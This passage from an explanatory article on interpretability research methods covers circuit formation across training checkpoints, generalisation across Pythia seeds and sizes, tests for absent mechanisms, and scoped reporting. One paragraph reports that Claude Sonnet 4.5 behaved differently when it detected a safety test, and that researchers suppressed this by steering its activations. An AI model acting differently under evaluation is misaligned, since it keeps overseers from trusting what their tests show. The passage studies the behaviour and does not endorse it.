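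Removing the same attention from a finished model could not have given this evidence. In the three-number model of circuit formation, the output is the product *a*·*b*·*c*, so setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. If *a* and *b* were in place long before *c*, only the growth of *c* would explain when the sudden improvement happened, but ablation would make all three look equally important.

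The question of which data caused a mechanism is also ambiguous. It can mean which documents would usually matter if someone reshuffled the data and retrained the model, or which documents mattered in the actual run, where later data tend to have more influence. *Position* warns that researchers often confuse the two.

Researchers can overinterpret results even when they study a model during training. The paper cites Yin and Steinhardt for the claim that language models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. Their experiments showed that some function-vector heads had earlier performed induction, but did not show that memorising the tasks caused this change.

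### Whether other models share it

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines an individual model by its architecture, starting weights and training data. A general claim should state which of these can vary and which aspects of the mechanism should stay the same. Trott lists five such aspects:

| Aspect | What two models would share |
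|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do the same job |
| Development | Heads that appear at a similar point in training |
| Position | Heads in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relations | Heads that interact with the same kinds of components, such as an induction head with a previous-token head |
| Configuration | Similar geometric arrangements of weights or activations |

Saying that two models have the same mechanism strictly requires only a shared function. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5.1 to serve the same function in two training runs, even if only their random seeds differ.

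Trott used previous-token heads to test development and position in 36 Pythia models, with nine random seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott gave the models sentences from English stories and measured how much each head attended to the token just before the current one.

In all four sizes, the highest score of any head began to rise at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve explained 95% of the variation across models and checkpoints. In larger models, the rise was steeper, reached a higher peak and tended to begin slightly earlier. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

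These results support only a rough claim about when this attention pattern appears. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, leaving only four for the remaining 142,000. The curves for two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. But any two curves that start low and end high will be strongly correlated. Even if one jumped at step 1,000 and the other at the next checkpoint Trott used, their correlation would be about 0.86.

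The curves follow the highest score in each model, so they would look the same if one head replaced another. Trott didn't ablate the heads, and acknowledges that their attention alone doesn't establish their function. All the models trained on the same data, so the results don't show that the timing would be similar with a different mix of text.

### Whether a mechanism is absent

A claim that a model lacks a mechanism is only as reliable as the test used to detect it. For example, Şahin and colleagues observed copying by attention to a neighbouring position, which a search for the usual attention pattern of induction heads could miss. Ablating a single head could also fail to reveal a mechanism if another head compensates.

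The mechanism may also be absent at the tested checkpoint but present at others. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer run, in-context learning appeared during training but was gone by the end. An analyst with only the final checkpoint might wrongly conclude that this architecture and training data can't produce in-context learning.

A positive control can show that the test works, at least in a model known to have the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed one because they reported no difference in how language models copy rare and common tokens. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two tasks relied on different groups of components. Their method for comparing circuits also found this difference, which makes its negative result for rare and common tokens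 more credible.

Even so, it could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The team also didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. Anyone who claims that something is absent should report limits like these, including the smallest effect that their test would probably have found.

### When one checkpoint is enough

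People deciding whether to use a deployed model mainly care about that checkpoint. A claim that one of its heads affects a certain answer can be true whatever happened during training. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved differently when its inputs suggested a safety test. Researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness of testing, then evaluated how the model behaved. They didn't need to know how the awareness had developed.

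*Position* accepts that such short-term measures are often necessary, but objects that they can be fragile and don't help developers prevent the same problem in the next model.

Trott considers the related objection that generalisation doesn't matter because interpretability should describe individual models. Trott replies that most researchers in the field want general findings, which would save them from starting again with every model. Automated tools that quickly find the circuits in each new model could make general findings less important, but Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory to explain how the models resemble one another. That is a good reason for scientists to study generalisation, but it matters less to someone who only has to check one model.

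A finding from one checkpoint can also hold at others if it describes a function instead of particular heads. The indirect-object algorithm that Tigges and colleagues described from the final checkpoint also applied to many earlier ones, but a list of its heads would not have. Researchers still can't assume that a finding holds at other checkpoints without checking them.

Updating a deployed model also replaces one checkpoint with another. If a safety monitor depends on a certain head, someone has to test that head again after each update.

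### Choosing checkpoints and reporting the scope

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim:

1. State the behaviour, the component, the inputs and the checkpoint.
2. Test the component at that checkpoint, and repeat the test with other inputs. Compare the results with those for random components and, if possible, for the untrained network. *Position* notes that some interpretability methods give plausible results even for networks with random weights.
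3. If the claim concerns only this checkpoint, report the result and stop.
4. For a claim about formation or persistence, begin with checkpoints at doubling numbers of tokens, then add more wherever the scores change. Include several late checkpoints, and screen every head at each one.
5. For a claim about other models, repeat the analysis with different seeds first, then with other sizes and training data. Match heads by function, not by number.
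6. For a claim about cause, change the component's formation in a new training run and compare it with a control run.
7. Report the number of training tokens, the type of ablation and the number of seeds. Sheng and Fu also recommend reporting the scoring rule, thresholds, tie-breaking rule, random baseline and the level at which circuits are compared.

Suppose a researcher claims that "head 5.1 performs induction in this model". The model has 12 layers of 12 heads and has been trained on 100 billion tokens. The researcher counts a head as an induction head if it puts at least half of its attention on the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The values in this example are invented.

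| Evidence | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|
| At the final checkpoint, head 5.1 puts 80% of its attention on the token that followed the earlier copy in repeated random sequences. | Head 5.1 attends like an induction head. |
| Mean ablation of head 5.1 lowers copying accuracy from 90% to 60%. Ablating a random head in layer 5 lowers it to 89%. | Copying random tokens partly depends on head 5.1. |
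| Ablating heads 6.4 and 7.2 as well lowers accuracy to 12%. | Other heads also contribute. |
| On repeated names in news articles, ablating head 5.1 lowers accuracy from 95% to 94%. | The model depends on this head much less for these names. |
| At 4 billion tokens, copying accuracy is already 70%. Head 4.7 is the only induction head, and ablating head 5.1 has no effect. Head 5.1 passes the threshold at 8 billion tokens and at every later checkpoint tested. | Head 5.1 began to meet the definition between 4 and 8 billion tokens, after the model had learned to copy. |
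| Models from three other seeds have induction heads in layers 4 to 7, but head 5.1 is not one of them. | All four runs produced induction heads, but their positions varied. |

If the researcher had only the final checkpoint, the last two rows would be missing, and the report could say nothing about when the head formed or about other runs. With all the evidence, a correctly limited statement would be:

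> At 100 billion training tokens, head 5.1 contributes to copying repeated random tokens. Mean-ablating it lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, and at least one other head also contributes. The effect on repeated names in news articles is only one percentage point. Head 5.1 has met our attention threshold at every checkpoint tested from 8 billion tokens onwards, but the model could already copy at 4 billion. Three other seeds also produced induction heads, in different positions. We did not test other training data, further training or the learning of tasks from examples, and we did not intervene in the head's formation.
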